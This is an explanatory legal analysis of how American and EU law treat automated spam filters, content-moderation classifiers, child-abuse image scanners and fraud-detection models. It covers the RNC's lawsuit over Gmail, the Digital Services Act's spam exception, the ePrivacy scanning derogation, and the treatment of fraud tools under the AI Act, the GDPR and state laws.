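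In 2022 Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University published *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*. They opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, subscribed them to the mailing lists of presidential, Senate and House candidates, and over five months tracked whether more than 300,000 campaign emails went to the inbox or to spam. In accounts where the researchers left the mail untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic candidates' emails. Outlook and Yahoo marked Democratic emails as spam more often than Republican ones, by about 20 percentage points at Outlook and 14 at Yahoo. In some accounts, the researchers also read messages, marked them as spam or moved them out of the spam folder, and Gmail adjusted to these actions much faster than the other two services.

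The study is good evidence that a Republican email had a very different chance of reaching a new Gmail inbox than a Democratic one. It is weak evidence that anyone intended the difference, and the researchers wrote that they had no reason to think any of the services had created the bias deliberately. The campaigns may have differed in how often they sent email, how they built their lists and how many recipients complained. The figures also don't show which filter made more mistakes. If one party's campaigns sent more unwanted mail, an accurate filter would catch more of it.

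Three Republican Party committees first took the figures to the Federal Election Commission, complaining that the filter amounted to an unlawful contribution to Democratic candidates. Google (2022) denied that the filter was partisan. The Commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, accepting that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons.

### The Republican National Committee's lawsuit

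In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google. It alleged that since December 2021 Gmail had been sending nearly all of the RNC's emails to spam for short periods each month, usually near the end, when the RNC's fundraising did best. Google does not tell senders whether their messages reach the inbox, so the RNC had to infer this from a vendor's estimates. Callers are now entitled to an automatic notice when a carrier blocks their calls, but email senders have no similar right.

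In *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the suit under paragraph (A). It held that Google could reasonably regard mass marketing emails as objectionable, even when recipients had signed up for them at some point. That left good faith, which the court called a relatively close question. It gave three main reasons for siding with Google:

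- The North Carolina study attributed no motive to Google, and Gmail's quick response to users suggested a more plausible cause than political hostility.
- Google had worked with the RNC for nearly a year and had even given its staff a training session on bulk email.
- The RNC had sent two versions of one email that differed only in their links to a donation page. One version reached inboxes at a normal rate, while almost all copies of the other went to spam.

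The test with the two emails is the most informative of these, because it held the sender and the message constant. If Gmail had been blocking the RNC for its politics, both versions should have failed. The RNC's lawyer conceded that the test did not support a finding of discrimination by sender or political content. But the test does not explain why the problem recurred each month, and Google never gave an explanation that the RNC's vendors accepted.

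The court also rejected the claim that Gmail was a common carrier under California law. It reasoned that Gmail receives and stores messages that other computers have carried, and that a carrier's duty to deliver everything would stop email providers from filtering spam. The FCC had predicted a similar problem for text messages, although phone companies block calls and are still common carriers.

The RNC filed an amended complaint. Google replied that the complaint contained an innocent explanation for the diversions, since it put the RNC's average complaint rate at 0.14%, or 40% above the recommended ceiling. The RNC could point out that 0.14% was still well below the 0.30% that Google told senders to avoid. It also had a new argument that the diversions had stopped around the time it sued, even though it sent more email in the run-up to the November 2022 election than it had earlier.

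In July 2024 the same judge refused Google immunity under paragraph (A) because he found the timing suspicious enough to make bad faith plausible at that early stage. He also refused it under Section 230(c)(1), reasoning that the provision concerns harm from what a service publishes, while the RNC was complaining about what Gmail did not deliver. He said paragraph (B) might apply if Gmail was merely carrying out each user's wishes, but refused immunity there too because the RNC alleged that Google itself made at least some of the decisions. Goldman objects that dozens of courts have applied Section 230(c)(1) to removals, and that a theory about timing should not be enough to defeat a good-faith defence.

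Google won, although the judge said the alleged discrimination would be "certainly concerning" if true. He found no California law against it. The state's civil rights statute did not cover political affiliation, and Gmail users had suffered no substantial injury because they could open their spam folders at any time. He left the policy question to legislators.

On appeal, the RNC's lawyer accepted that a common carrier may always filter out dangerous or harmful material. Judge Michelle Friedland answered that spam is "kind of in the eye of the beholder", according to Courthouse News. Her remark shows the weakness in the RNC's position, since a rule that permits filtering only for danger would cover phishing and malware but not unwelcome mail such as fake-discount offers and endless newsletters, which most people also want filtered.

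In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 16 January, relying only on state law. The RNC was not a Gmail user, had no special relationship with Google, and alleged no continuing harm that an injunction could stop. The judges added that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering. They did not address Section 230 or the First Amendment, and their decision is not binding precedent. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, expected the RNC to seek Supreme Court review. The ordinary deadline for seeking it, even with the longest extension, passed in June 2026, so the suit appears to be over.

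### The Federal Trade Commission's letter

While the appeal was pending, the dispute moved to a regulator. In August 2025 the New York Post reported that Gmail was flagging links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. Two weeks later Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), Ferguson argued that partisan filtering might breach both parts of the ban, because consumers expect to hear from the candidates they choose. He threatened a possible investigation but did not announce one (Axios, *Scoop*, 2025).

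The letter relied on news reports and complaints rather than a test of the filter. Companies that track spam offered another explanation. Krebs on Security (2025) interviewed operators of "spamtraps", unused email addresses that should never receive a newsletter. They said that WinRed's emails hit their traps far more often than those of ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs a widely used blocklist, said the content was irrelevant: "It's the mechanics." Hitting a spamtrap suggests that a sender bought or scraped its list. This evidence doesn't show how Gmail weighs such signals, and a sender can hit more traps by sending more mail. Still, it gives a specific reason why Gmail's filter might treat two platforms with similar messages differently.

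The unfairness theory is also difficult because the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. The California judge had already found, under state law, that Gmail users suffered no substantial harm when the filter occasionally diverted emails they wanted. A banner warning that a link is unsafe is more serious than a spam folder because it may deter a willing donor from clicking. Deception is the more promising theory because, if Google told users that its filter ignored politics and the FTC could prove otherwise, the case would concern a false statement about a product.

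### Feeds, inboxes and editorial judgment

Google's trade associations took their constitutional answer to both the RNC and the FTC from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate what users post. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications, as a challenge to a whole statute requires. To guide them, the majority explained that when a service such as Facebook compiles a feed of other people's posts and removes or demotes some under its own standards, it makes editorial choices that the First Amendment protects. A state may not override those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions. Justice Alito and two colleagues thought this part of the opinion was unnecessary and not binding.

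The majority limited its discussion to feeds such as Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page. It noted that the lower courts had not examined how a service like Gmail filters incoming mail, and it suggested that curating a feed and transmitting direct messages might "involve different levels of editorial choice". In a footnote, it also excluded from its discussion feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and don't apply the service's own content standards.

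In their *Brief of Amici Curiae NetChoice and Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), NetChoice and CCIA, which count Google as a member, told the Ninth Circuit that Gmail sorts messages into categories, bans harassment and fraud, and decides for itself what counts as spam. They called these decisions "judgment calls". They argued that using machine learning does not change this, because the software carries out human priorities, and that providers compete on the quality of their filtering.

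The comparison works better for some parts of Gmail than for others. Facebook assembles the selection of posts in its feed, whereas people opening an inbox expect to see whatever others sent them, minus the junk, and probably don't regard the result as Google's message. But Gmail's policies go beyond user preferences, and a ban on harassment requires much the same judgment in an email as in a post.

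### The same filter as tool and as editor

Google described its spam filter in two ways in a single court motion. It called the filter a "technical means" made available to its users when claiming immunity under Section 230(c)(2)(B), and called its choices about arranging and displaying emails an "essential editorial function" when claiming immunity under Section 230(c)(1). The trade associations then used the editorial description to claim constitutional protection.

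American procedure lets a defendant argue in the alternative, and most of these claims can be true together. Paragraph (A) bases a provider's immunity on its judgment that material is objectionable, so a company can claim that immunity and call its decision editorial without contradicting itself, even though the filter also protects users from malware. Similarly, a newspaper can reject an advertisement both because it is fraudulent and because the editor dislikes it.

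Section 230(c)(1) is harder to reconcile with *Moody*, because it protects a service from liability for other people's information, while *Moody* treats a curated feed as the service's own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230(c)(1). The case concerned a dangerous video that TikTok had recommended to a child, not a decision to block content. Section 230(c)(2) would still cover blocking even if other courts adopted the same reasoning.

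The claims conflict most clearly over who decides what is spam. According to Courthouse News, Google's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that Gmail users determine which emails go to spam. NetChoice and CCIA told the same court that Gmail acts on its own determinations and not only on users' reports. The more the filter follows each user's reports, the stronger Google's claim under paragraph (B), but the closer Gmail comes to the purely user-driven systems that *Moody* did not address. If the filter mostly applies Google's own standards, the constitutional claim is stronger but, on the California judge's reading, the claim under paragraph (B) is weaker. *Zango* supports the opposite reading of paragraph (B), because it protected a vendor that chose what to block.

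Gmail probably does some of each, and different parts of the filter could deserve different legal treatment. To decide, a court would need evidence of how much weight the filter gives to a user's own reports, other users' reports and Google's policies. The RNC's case ended before either side had to produce that evidence.

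## Moderation duties and their exceptions in European law

The RNC had to infer from a vendor's estimates that Gmail was diverting its emails. When a post disappears from a social network in Europe, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the network to tell its author what it did and why, and to consider any complaint. The duty to explain has an exception for one kind of spam. Private messages mostly fall under other laws, which treat a spam filter and a scanner for child abuse images very differently.

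The Act defines content moderation as what a service does, with or without automation, to detect, identify and address illegal content or content that breaks the service's terms. That includes removing or demoting a post, cutting off its advertising income and suspending an account. The definition has no exception for security. A social network that removes a link to malware because its terms forbid malware is moderating content, just as when it removes an insult.

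The duties depend on the type of service. Every intermediary must publish terms that explain its moderation, including any use of algorithms. Hosting services, which store what users supply, must also give reasons for their restrictions. Online platforms, which store material and show it to the public, must also run a complaints system, take part in out-of-court dispute settlement and send their statements of reasons to a public database. Most small companies are exempt from these platform duties.

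### A removed post and a removed spam message

Suppose a user of a large social network posts the wrong date for an election, and a classifier removes the post.

1. When the removal takes effect, at the latest, the network must send the author a statement of reasons. It has to cover the facts, the law or rule that the post broke, and the ways to appeal. It must also disclose whether automated means detected the post or played a part in the decision.
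2. The author has at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and the network may not leave it to software alone.
3. The author can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The author pays little or nothing, but the body's decision does not bind the network. The author can also go to court at any stage.
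4. The network sends the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database.

Now suppose somebody controls 3,000 fake accounts that all post the same comment offering half-price phones that don't exist. The same classifier removes the comments. Article 17, which creates the duty to give reasons, does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so this sender, unlike the first, has no right to reasons under it.

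| | Wrong election date | Fake phone offers |
|---|---|---|
| Terms published in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of reasons | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of automation | In the statement | Only in the network's general reports |
| Internal complaint | Yes | Yes, on the Act's wording |
| Out-of-court settlement | Yes | Yes, on the Act's wording |
| Entry in the public database | Yes | Not required |
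| Access to a court | Yes | Yes |

The exception for spam removes the platform's duty to explain its decision, but not the user's right to appeal. The article on complaints covers any decision that content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, and it contains no exception for spam. In practice, a sender who receives no explanation may not know there is anything to appeal. The six-month period for complaints starts on the day the platform informs the user, so it is also unclear when it starts for a user the platform never informs. Platforms have some protection against spammers who try to flood the complaints system, because after a warning they may stop processing complaints from people who often file plainly unfounded ones.

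Appeals help users who know about them. According to the Commission, the certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People probably appeal the decisions they think are most clearly wrong, so this figure is not an error rate for moderation in general.

### How far the spam exception reaches

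The exception covers only content that is deceptive, high-volume and commercial, whether or not it is labelled a security matter. A phishing message written for one company's accountant is not high-volume, false voting dates posted by a network of bots are usually not commercial, and an honest offer that a shop posts in forty local groups is not deceptive. The platform owes all of these senders a statement of reasons if it has their contact details. The Act's preamble narrows the exception further by tying it to deliberate manipulation of the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts.

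The exception is reasonable because an explanation would mainly help the owner of the 3,000 fake accounts evade the filter. But the platform first decides whether the exception applies. If its classifier misclassifies the honest shop as a spammer, the shop gets no statement, and the database may have no record of the decision. The platform has then breached Article 17, since the shop's offer was not deceptive, but the shopkeeper has little means of discovering the breach. American senders of text messages have much the same problem.

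Regulators still have some evidence. Spam removal is content moderation under the Act, so the platform must cover it in its transparency reports, along with indicators of how accurate its automated tools are. These aggregate figures could reveal a filter with a high error rate, but they would not help the shopkeeper find out what happened to one offer.

### What the public database shows

For each statement in the database, platforms must say whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months. Software had detected and decided on most of the rule-breaking content, but X reported using no automation. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X.

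Such gaps may reflect how companies fill in the forms as much as how they moderate. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), compared 353 million records from eight large social networks with the networks' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data had the most inconsistencies. Both studies cover the database's first months, so they are weak evidence about moderation in 2026.

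The database has a category for scams and fraud, and platforms can add keywords such as phishing or inauthentic accounts, so it publishes many decisions that an engineer would call security work. But any count of scams in it is too low by an unknown amount, because the spam exception leaves out the bulk campaigns that produce the most removals. A platform that applies the exception broadly will appear to remove less spam than one that applies it narrowly, even if their filters are identical.

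### Enforcement over too much and too little filtering

Two recent cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, show the Act working in both directions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises about complaints binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their appeal in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta will also put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, where users previously needed 11 to 20. The changes are modest, and the Commission took more than two and a half years to secure them after opening the case in April 2024.

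Three days later the Commission accused Meta of filtering too little. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it argued that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. Millions of these had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and many used AI-generated or altered material to suggest that a public figure had profited from an investment. The Commission said Meta had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk. It suggested verifying advertisers, exchanging warning signals with banks and training human reviewers. Meta can reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

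The scam case is based on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It puts pressure on Meta to remove more bulk commercial deception, the one area where it need not explain individual removals. An honest advertiser whose advertisement a stricter filter removed would still have a right to a statement of reasons, but might not receive one if Meta mistook the advertisement for part of a bulk scam.

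X hid the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, from search results after its software mistakenly linked a post to child sexual exploitation. The post was about the Commission's proposal to scan messages for abuse material. Mekić sued, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached the Act by failing to give a proper explanation. Article 17's duty to give reasons applied because the filter had restricted a user's account, even though almost everyone would call the filter's purpose protective.

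### Private standards on spam, phishing and malware

Some voluntary standards exempt more than the Act does. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups and academics issued in 2018 and revised in 2021, call for companies to notify every user whose content they remove. The Principles allow exceptions, such as for spam, phishing or malware, as long as the company sets them out clearly in its rules. A company could therefore remove a single phishing link without notice and still follow the Principles, but in the EU it would have to give the sender a statement of reasons.

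Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel whose rulings on individual posts the company has agreed to follow, has a similar gap. The bylaws Facebook published in January 2020 excluded spam from users' appeals to the Board. On that wording, a user whose political post Meta wrongly removed as spam could not appeal, because the Board's power to hear the case would depend on how Meta had labelled the post. The Act protects that user better, because it defines its exception by what the content is and a court can check whether the platform applied it correctly.

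### How private messages came under confidentiality rules

The Digital Services Act's platform duties do not normally cover email and private chats, because these messages go to a limited number of people chosen by the sender. The main law for these services is the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Article 5 forbids anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications without consent or legal authority. Article 4 requires providers to protect the security of their services.

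In February 2006 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national privacy authorities, considered how these two articles applied to email filters. Osborne Clarke's *EU data watchdogs strike blow for deliverability* summarises its opinion. The authorities thought the security duty could justify virus scanning, and spam filtering too if the volume of spam threatened the network's operation. A provider might also need a spam filter to deliver the service it had promised. They worried that false positives could interfere with free speech, and urged providers to let customers opt out and inspect their blocked mail.

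The authorities took a much stricter view of searching emails for particular content. According to Crowell's *European Data Protection Watch Dog Outlaws E-Mail Content Screening* (2006), they held that screening for unlawful material was not a necessary security measure, even when automated. A provider needed the users' consent or a specific legal basis. The opinion was not binding, but its distinction between security measures and content screening mattered fifteen years later.

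For most of that time, the distinction had little effect on the large web companies. The ePrivacy Directive covered "electronic communications services", a term that fitted phone and internet providers. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Gmail was not such a service, because it did not consist mainly of carrying signals. The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, was then the only law governing the scanning of messages for child abuse material.

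On 21 December 2020, a new telecommunications code changed the definition of electronic communications services, bringing webmail, internet calls and messaging apps under the ePrivacy Directive. Legislators wanted these services to follow the same privacy rules as phone companies. Companies that searched private messages for abuse images now needed an exemption from the confidentiality rules, although neither the scanners nor their stated purpose had changed. They could still filter viruses and spam as a matter of security.

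Scanning for child abuse images and scanning for malware often use similar techniques. To find known abuse images, a provider computes a short digital signature, or hash, from each picture and compares it with hashes of images that a child-protection organisation has already verified. Many virus scanners likewise compare files with signatures of known malware. European law separates the two uses by purpose. A virus scanner protects the service and its users' devices. Abuse images do not harm the network that carries them, and scanning for them protects children, who may never have used the service.

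### The gap in 2021 and the temporary exemption

Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU when the new definition took effect, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that receives most reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, said that reports concerning the EU fell by 58% in the following 18 weeks. The fall shows how much detection depended on one company's decision, but it doesn't measure how many children went without help, because many reports concern copies of the same images and some concern lawful material.

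Legislators restored the practice with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2021), a temporary exemption from part of another law. It let providers voluntarily scan for known and new abuse images and for "grooming", in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Legislators expected to replace it with a permanent law within three years. The Commission proposed one in May 2022, but negotiations stalled, and the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

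The exception then lapsed. The Commission had asked for two more years, while Parliament wanted a shorter extension with a narrower scope. Talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed. Members of Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

On 4 April, the day after the ePrivacy derogation expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They blamed the EU for failing to provide legal certainty. Without the derogation, scanning private messages needed some other authority, such as a national law, and not all member states had one. The companies therefore took a legal risk that Meta, then called Facebook, had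 declined to take in 2020. Confidentiality law was much the same in both periods without a derogation, so the size of any fall in detections depended heavily on how companies judged that risk.

In July Parliament dropped its demand for judicial review and asked only to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. The member states agreed on 23 July. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), applies until 3 April 2028.

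### What the exemption demands of a scanner

The 2026 regulation sets conditions that no EU law imposes on an ordinary spam filter:

- The provider must assess the effect on privacy beforehand, consult the data-protection authority and use the least intrusive technology available. Providers with existing systems have a few months to complete the consultation.
- Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but may not work out what a conversation is about.
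- A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation. The regulation does not require that check for images already in the database.
- The provider must publish yearly figures on the data it scanned, the cases it found, users' complaints and the errors of each technology.
- It must delete the data on a suspected case within 12 months at most.

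Providers must tell all users that they scan under the exemption. They must also explain the routes to redress to anyone whose content they remove or whose account they block. The regulation does not require them to notify someone they report to the police without removing content or blocking an account. A warning could let an offender destroy evidence, but without one, an innocent person may first learn of the mistake from an investigator. Users do have a general right to go to court.

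Although the scanner has a protective purpose, it has to meet stricter rules than the spam filter because it searches private conversations for evidence of a crime and passes what it finds to the authorities.

### The arguments over scanning

Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, defended the Commission's 2022 proposal by comparing the scanning with spam and malware filters. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, rejects the comparison in its *Briefing on the fundamental differences between spam/malware filters and CSA detection* (2025). It points out that a spam filter reports to the recipient, who can open the spam folder and correct a mistake, while an abuse scanner reports to outsiders. Independent experts can examine an open-source spam filter, but they can't freely test a scanner whose list of images is secret and illegal to view.

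Some of these differences are weaker than EDRi suggests. It was writing about compulsory scanning, so its point that the law doesn't require spam filters doesn't distinguish them from the voluntary scanning now in force. Many spam filters are also secret, and some delete malware without showing it to anyone. But the consequences of a match differ greatly. A spam filter that wrongly flags a family's holiday photograph sends the email to a folder, whereas an abuse scanner that flags the same photograph may expose the parents to a criminal investigation.

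Police and child-protection groups defend scanning. When Parliament let the exemption lapse, Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, calls the matching of known images effective and privacy-preserving. A coalition of child-rights groups wants a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming, because matching known images cannot reveal a child who is being abused now.

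Privacy authorities accept the aim but object to scanning everyone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises EU institutions on privacy, argued in *Opinion 7/2026 on the Proposal for a Regulation extending the application* (2026) that the rules gave providers too much discretion over whom to monitor and how. The regulation requires "strict necessity" but has no effective safeguard against indiscriminate scanning. The Supervisor had suggested limiting scanning to a defined subset of communications, and had warned in 2024 of relatively high error rates, especially in detecting new images and grooming. The software may also flag pictures that people make and share consensually.

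The opinion also pointed out that an exemption from the ePrivacy Directive does not supply the separate legal basis that the GDPR requires for handling personal data. Providers have relied on at least three such bases, including their own "legitimate interests". In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a commercial company generally cannot use that basis to collect data for the police, although the GDPR's preamble accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The Supervisor recommended making detection a task in the public interest, but legislators did not do so. The July regulation repeats that it provides no legal ground under the GDPR, so a company that meets every condition of the exemption could still lose a case under data-protection law.

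The case for scanning is strongest for known images, where the software looks for copies of images people have already checked. It is weaker for grooming, because the software has to judge ambiguous conversations and real cases are rare among billions of messages. Having a person confirm each match before it is reported reduces the harm from errors, but when the software is wrong, a stranger reads an innocent person's private messages.

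### The permanent law

Negotiators on the permanent law have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. At least nine member states want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants it to cover only known images and specific users, with prior approval, which would make it more like a search under a warrant than a spam filter. A Commission representative has argued that legal uncertainty already keeps some providers from scanning at scale.

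Excluding encrypted messages would not end protective filtering in encrypted apps. According to EDRi, WhatsApp warns users of suspicious links by checking them on the phone, without sending any information elsewhere. An abuse scanner could also run on the phone, but it would have to report a match to somebody outside the conversation, which the encryption is meant to prevent.

Parliament and the member states have scheduled their next negotiating session for 8 December 2026. If they fail to agree, providers can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the July regulation until April 2028.

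## Fraud detection in laws on automated decisions

The classifiers that score messages can also score people. Banks use them to predict which borrowers won't repay and to spot customers using a stolen identity, and welfare agencies use them to pick out suspicious claims. Someone wrongly flagged can lose a loan, a bank account or several months' income. Laws in Europe and the United States cover automated decisions with such serious effects, and most of them treat fraud detection more leniently than related decisions.

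### Credit and benefits under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies many of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, many of which it identifies through a list of uses in Annex III. The maker must test and document the system. An organisation that uses it must assign people to oversee it and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Those affected can then ask for an explanation of its role.

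Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Point 5(a), which has no exception for fraud detection, covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits.

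Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that looks for forged bank statements in loan applications is not high-risk, but one that looks for signs of fraud in applications for sickness benefit is high-risk, even if a case handler investigates every application it flags. The Commission reasons that a flag exposes the claimant to further scrutiny, delay or refusal.

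A bank's fraud flag can do the same to a loan applicant, so the effect alone doesn't explain the distinction. The guidelines also describe benefit claimants as typically dependent on the payment and vulnerable in relation to the authority, whereas a rejected borrower can usually try another lender. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two differently, but a weaker one for bank accounts, which the Commission counts among essential financial services.

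The exception in point 5(b) applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, which the maker defines. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a fraud tool stays outside the high-risk category even if a bank uses its output to assess creditworthiness. This is in tension with another passage in the guidelines, which treats linked systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision, to stop companies from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. If a bank feeds a fraud score into its credit model, it could cite the first passage, while a regulator could cite the second.

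Systems for detecting money laundering don't qualify for the fraud exception, but they are outside point 5(b) anyway unless a bank also uses them to assess creditworthiness. The entry on pricing life and health insurance has no fraud exception, so an insurer can keep a fraud tool out of the high-risk category only if the tool is separate from its pricing system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply from August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such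 as lifts.

### Fraud and network security in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to credit models and fraud models alike. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can insist on human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards.

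Three recitals, explanatory passages in the preamble that aren't binding, mention fraud or security:

- Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise.
- Recital 47 says that a company has a legitimate interest in processing personal data if this is strictly necessary to prevent fraud.
- Recital 49 says much the same about network security, such as stopping malicious code and attacks that flood a server.

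The last two give a company a legal basis for processing the data, but they don't exempt the company from Article 22. Under Recital 71, a bank can't exempt itself by calling its model a fraud model, because a legislature has to authorise the decision. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their official tasks, so a welfare agency needs a basis in legislation even to process the data.

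The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. In December 2023 it held that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. Because the Court focused on the score's effect on the applicant, its reasoning would probably also cover a fraud score that a bank follows almost automatically. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

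### Exclusions in California and Colorado

American states have tried to exclude security software from laws on automated decisions by listing it as an exception. Businesses must follow the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. They exclude firewalls, virus scanners, and spam and robocall filters, provided that these do not replace human decision-making. A business must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn them. It may leave details out of its notices and explanations if disclosing them would weaken its defences against fraud or security incidents.

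The rules do little for bank customers because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. This exemption includes most of the information a bank holds about its account holders.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a broader law, excluded cybersecurity, spam and robocall filtering, and anti-fraud technology without facial recognition from its definition of high-risk systems, unless the tool made, or was a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", such as granting or refusing a loan, a job or housing. But a system was high-risk only if it met that same condition, so the exclusion exempted nothing the law would otherwise have covered. California's proviso is circular in the same way. In both states, the list mainly reassures makers of security software that their ordinary products are not covered,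 and in the cases that matter, coverage depends on the tool's effect.

A separate clause in the 2024 law gave fraud teams more protection. Under it, the law did not restrict a company's ability to prevent or detect fraud, identity theft or security incidents by means other than facial recognition. A company that relied on this clause had to prove that it qualified.

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Its start had been delayed to 30 June 2026, but in April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). A presidential order against state AI laws had also targeted it (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). In May the governor signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the first "was pretty aggressive" (quoted by CBS News, 2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless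 a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) kept the exclusions for virus scanners, firewalls, and spam and robocall filters, and removed the condition about consequential decisions. Under a separate provision, activities relating to "technologies used for fraud prevention" no longer count as consequential decisions, including identity verification, monitoring, and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". It is unclear whether "required under state or federal law" limits the whole exception or only the controls. If it limits only the controls, a company could close someone's account based on any fraud model without owing that person anything under the law.

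Colorado's new fraud exception also covers facial recognition, unlike the old one, and the clause that put the burden of proof on the company has been removed. Content moderation is on the same list of activities that don't count as consequential decisions. So labelling a function as either security or speech can take it outside the law.

### A frozen bank account

Suppose a bank's software gives a customer's account a high risk score and immediately freezes it, with no employee involved, so the customer can't pay the rent. The score may come from a credit model and predict that the customer won't repay an overdraft, or it may come from a fraud model and suggest that someone is moving stolen money through the account.

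| | Called a credit model | Called a fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, now | Human intervention, a chance to contest the freeze, and an explanation of how the model reached its result | The same, unless a law authorises the automatic freeze and sets its own safeguards |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Notice that a high-risk system is in use, and an explanation of its role | Nothing under the entry on credit |
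| Colorado, from January 2027 | Advance notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Probably nothing |

The label makes the most difference in Colorado and the least under the GDPR, whose main test is whether a machine alone made a decision with serious effects. The bank could try to avoid this test by having an employee approve each freeze. Article 22 no longer applies if the employee really considers the case and can reject the score, but the SCHUFA judgment gives the customer a good argument that it still applies when the employee almost always follows the score.

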